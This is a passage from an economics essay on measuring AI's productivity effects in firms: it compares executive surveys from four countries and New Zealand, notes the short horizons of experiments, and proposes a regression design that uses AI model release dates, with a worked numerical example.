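Another approach is to ask managers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90 per cent said it had not affected employment.

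New Zealand's government survey of November 2026 seems to show the opposite. Almost 60 per cent of firms using AI said it had increased worker productivity (Xinhua, *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI*, 2026). Nearly 90 per cent of them reported no change in overall employment, which agrees with the four-country survey.

The surveys disagree about productivity partly because their percentages are shares of different groups. The 60 per cent is a share of firms that use AI, which were 52 per cent of the nearly 10,000 that responded, so it equals about 31 per cent of all responding firms. The equivalent figure in the four-country survey is at most 11 per cent of all firms, or at most 16 per cent of firms that use AI if no firm without AI reported an effect.

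Differences in the survey questions explain some of the remaining gap. If AI halves the time an employee takes to write a report but the firm's sales and staff stay the same, an executive could truthfully say that worker productivity rose and that sales per employee did not. The New Zealand survey was also later and covered businesses with six or more staff (News Wire, *New Zealand businesses report fewer staff skill gaps, survey*, 2026).

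Neither survey measured productivity. Executives could easily overlook a 1 per cent change in sales per employee, so those who reported no effect may have missed a small one. They could also be too optimistic, like the developers in the METR trial. The same caution applies to the forecasts in the four-country survey. Executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while the US employees who answered the same questions expect employment at their firms to rise by 0.5 per cent.

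### What firm panels can still add

Experiments are usually short. Participants in METR's pilot worked for eight hours and the startup programme lasted ten weeks. Even Barwick and colleagues could follow sellers for only 16 months after the first tools launched. Reorganising a factory or developing a drug takes years, and McElheran and colleagues report early losses followed by gains in US manufacturing. A short experiment could miss the gains, or both the losses and the gains.

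Experiments also tend to leave out costs that arise elsewhere in the firm. A trial with support agents may show faster replies without counting the cost of the AI licences, the security review or the engineers who connected the assistant to the firm's database. These costs eventually reduce the firm's reported profit.

The other gap in the experimental evidence is large companies. Researchers can randomise customers or teams within a large company, but they can hardly assign AI to hundreds of large ones by lottery. Results from startups and small online sellers may not apply to a firm with 50,000 employees, long approval procedures and old computer systems. Panels of listed firms already contain such companies, with accounts that go back a decade or more.

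### A design for listed firms

A better study of listed firms could combine the strengths of both approaches by using the release dates of new AI models. A firm chooses when to adopt AI but not when its supplier releases a better model. Year effects could absorb the effect of a release, so researchers can compare groups of staff by how much they used AI beforehand and how much the new model improves on the old one at their work.

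The unit would be a function within a firm, such as software development or customer support. Let $u_{if}$ be the share of staff in function $f$ at firm $i$ who used AI just before the study began, from suppliers' usage records. Let $S_{ft}$ be the score of the best model released by quarter $t$ on a fixed test of that function's work. The exposure to better AI is then

$$E_{ift} = u_{if}\,S_{ft} \qquad (28)$$

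and the regression is

$$Y_{ift} = \beta E_{ift} + \alpha_{if} + \lambda_{it} + \tau_{ft} + \varepsilon_{ift} \qquad (29)$$

The outcome $Y_{ift}$ would be the logarithm of the time the function takes to complete a standard task, such as resolving a support request. The term $\alpha_{if}$ removes lasting differences between functions within each firm. Unlike the usual firm and year effects, the term $\lambda_{it}$ removes anything that affects a whole firm equally in a given quarter, such as a new chief executive or a surge in demand. The term $\tau_{ft}$ removes changes common to a function across all firms.

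Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher on the software test and no higher on the support test.

| | Staff using AI before release | Rise in exposure | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, software | 60% | 12 | −7% |
| Firm A, support | 20% | 0 | −1% |
| Firm B, software | 20% | 4 | −3% |
| Firm B, support | 60% | 0 | −1% |

Software teams improved by 6 points more than support teams at firm A, and by 2 points more at firm B. This 4-point difference corresponds to 8 extra points of exposure, so each point of exposure reduces completion time by about 0.5 per cent. If every developer used AI, a model that was 20 points better would reduce completion time by about 10 per cent.

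The estimate is still biased if, for other reasons, software teams that use AI heavily were improving faster relative to other functions in their firms. Releases that barely improve a model's software score provide a check. If heavy users' completion times fall just as much after those releases, a better model cannot be the cause.

A firm could go further by randomly choosing which teams get the new version first and keeping the others on the old one for eight weeks. Random assignment would make the assumption unnecessary, and few people should refuse to take part because nobody would have to work without AI.

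Before the first release, the researchers would publish the tests, the outcomes and the regression. They would also name the firm-level results to check later, such as operating margin and revenue per employee one and three years after each release. For these results, they would average each firm's exposure across its functions, weighted by payroll. This firm-level analysis could not include the effect $\lambda_{it}$, because each firm would have only one result per quarter, so it would provide weaker evidence than the comparison between functions. The researchers should therefore state in advance the smallest effect the firm-level analysis could reliably detect.

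Chatterji and colleagues have shown that suppliers' records can be linked to company accounts. However, they used only a random sample of the matched companies, to limit what the study disclosed about OpenAI's business, and 67 of the 534 companies with matched usage had started using ChatGPT Enterprise only after their latest available accounts. A national statistics office would be better placed to hold the data. It could combine the records of several competing suppliers under confidentiality rules, so that a firm would not be counted as a non-user just because it used a different supplier's AI, and it could wait for accounts that cover the period of use.

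The design would measure what better models add for staff who already use AI, so it would not show what a firm gains by adopting AI. It would also depend on tests that resemble the work. If a model scored higher because of skills that the firm's developers never need, exposure would be a noisy measure and the estimate would probably be too small.
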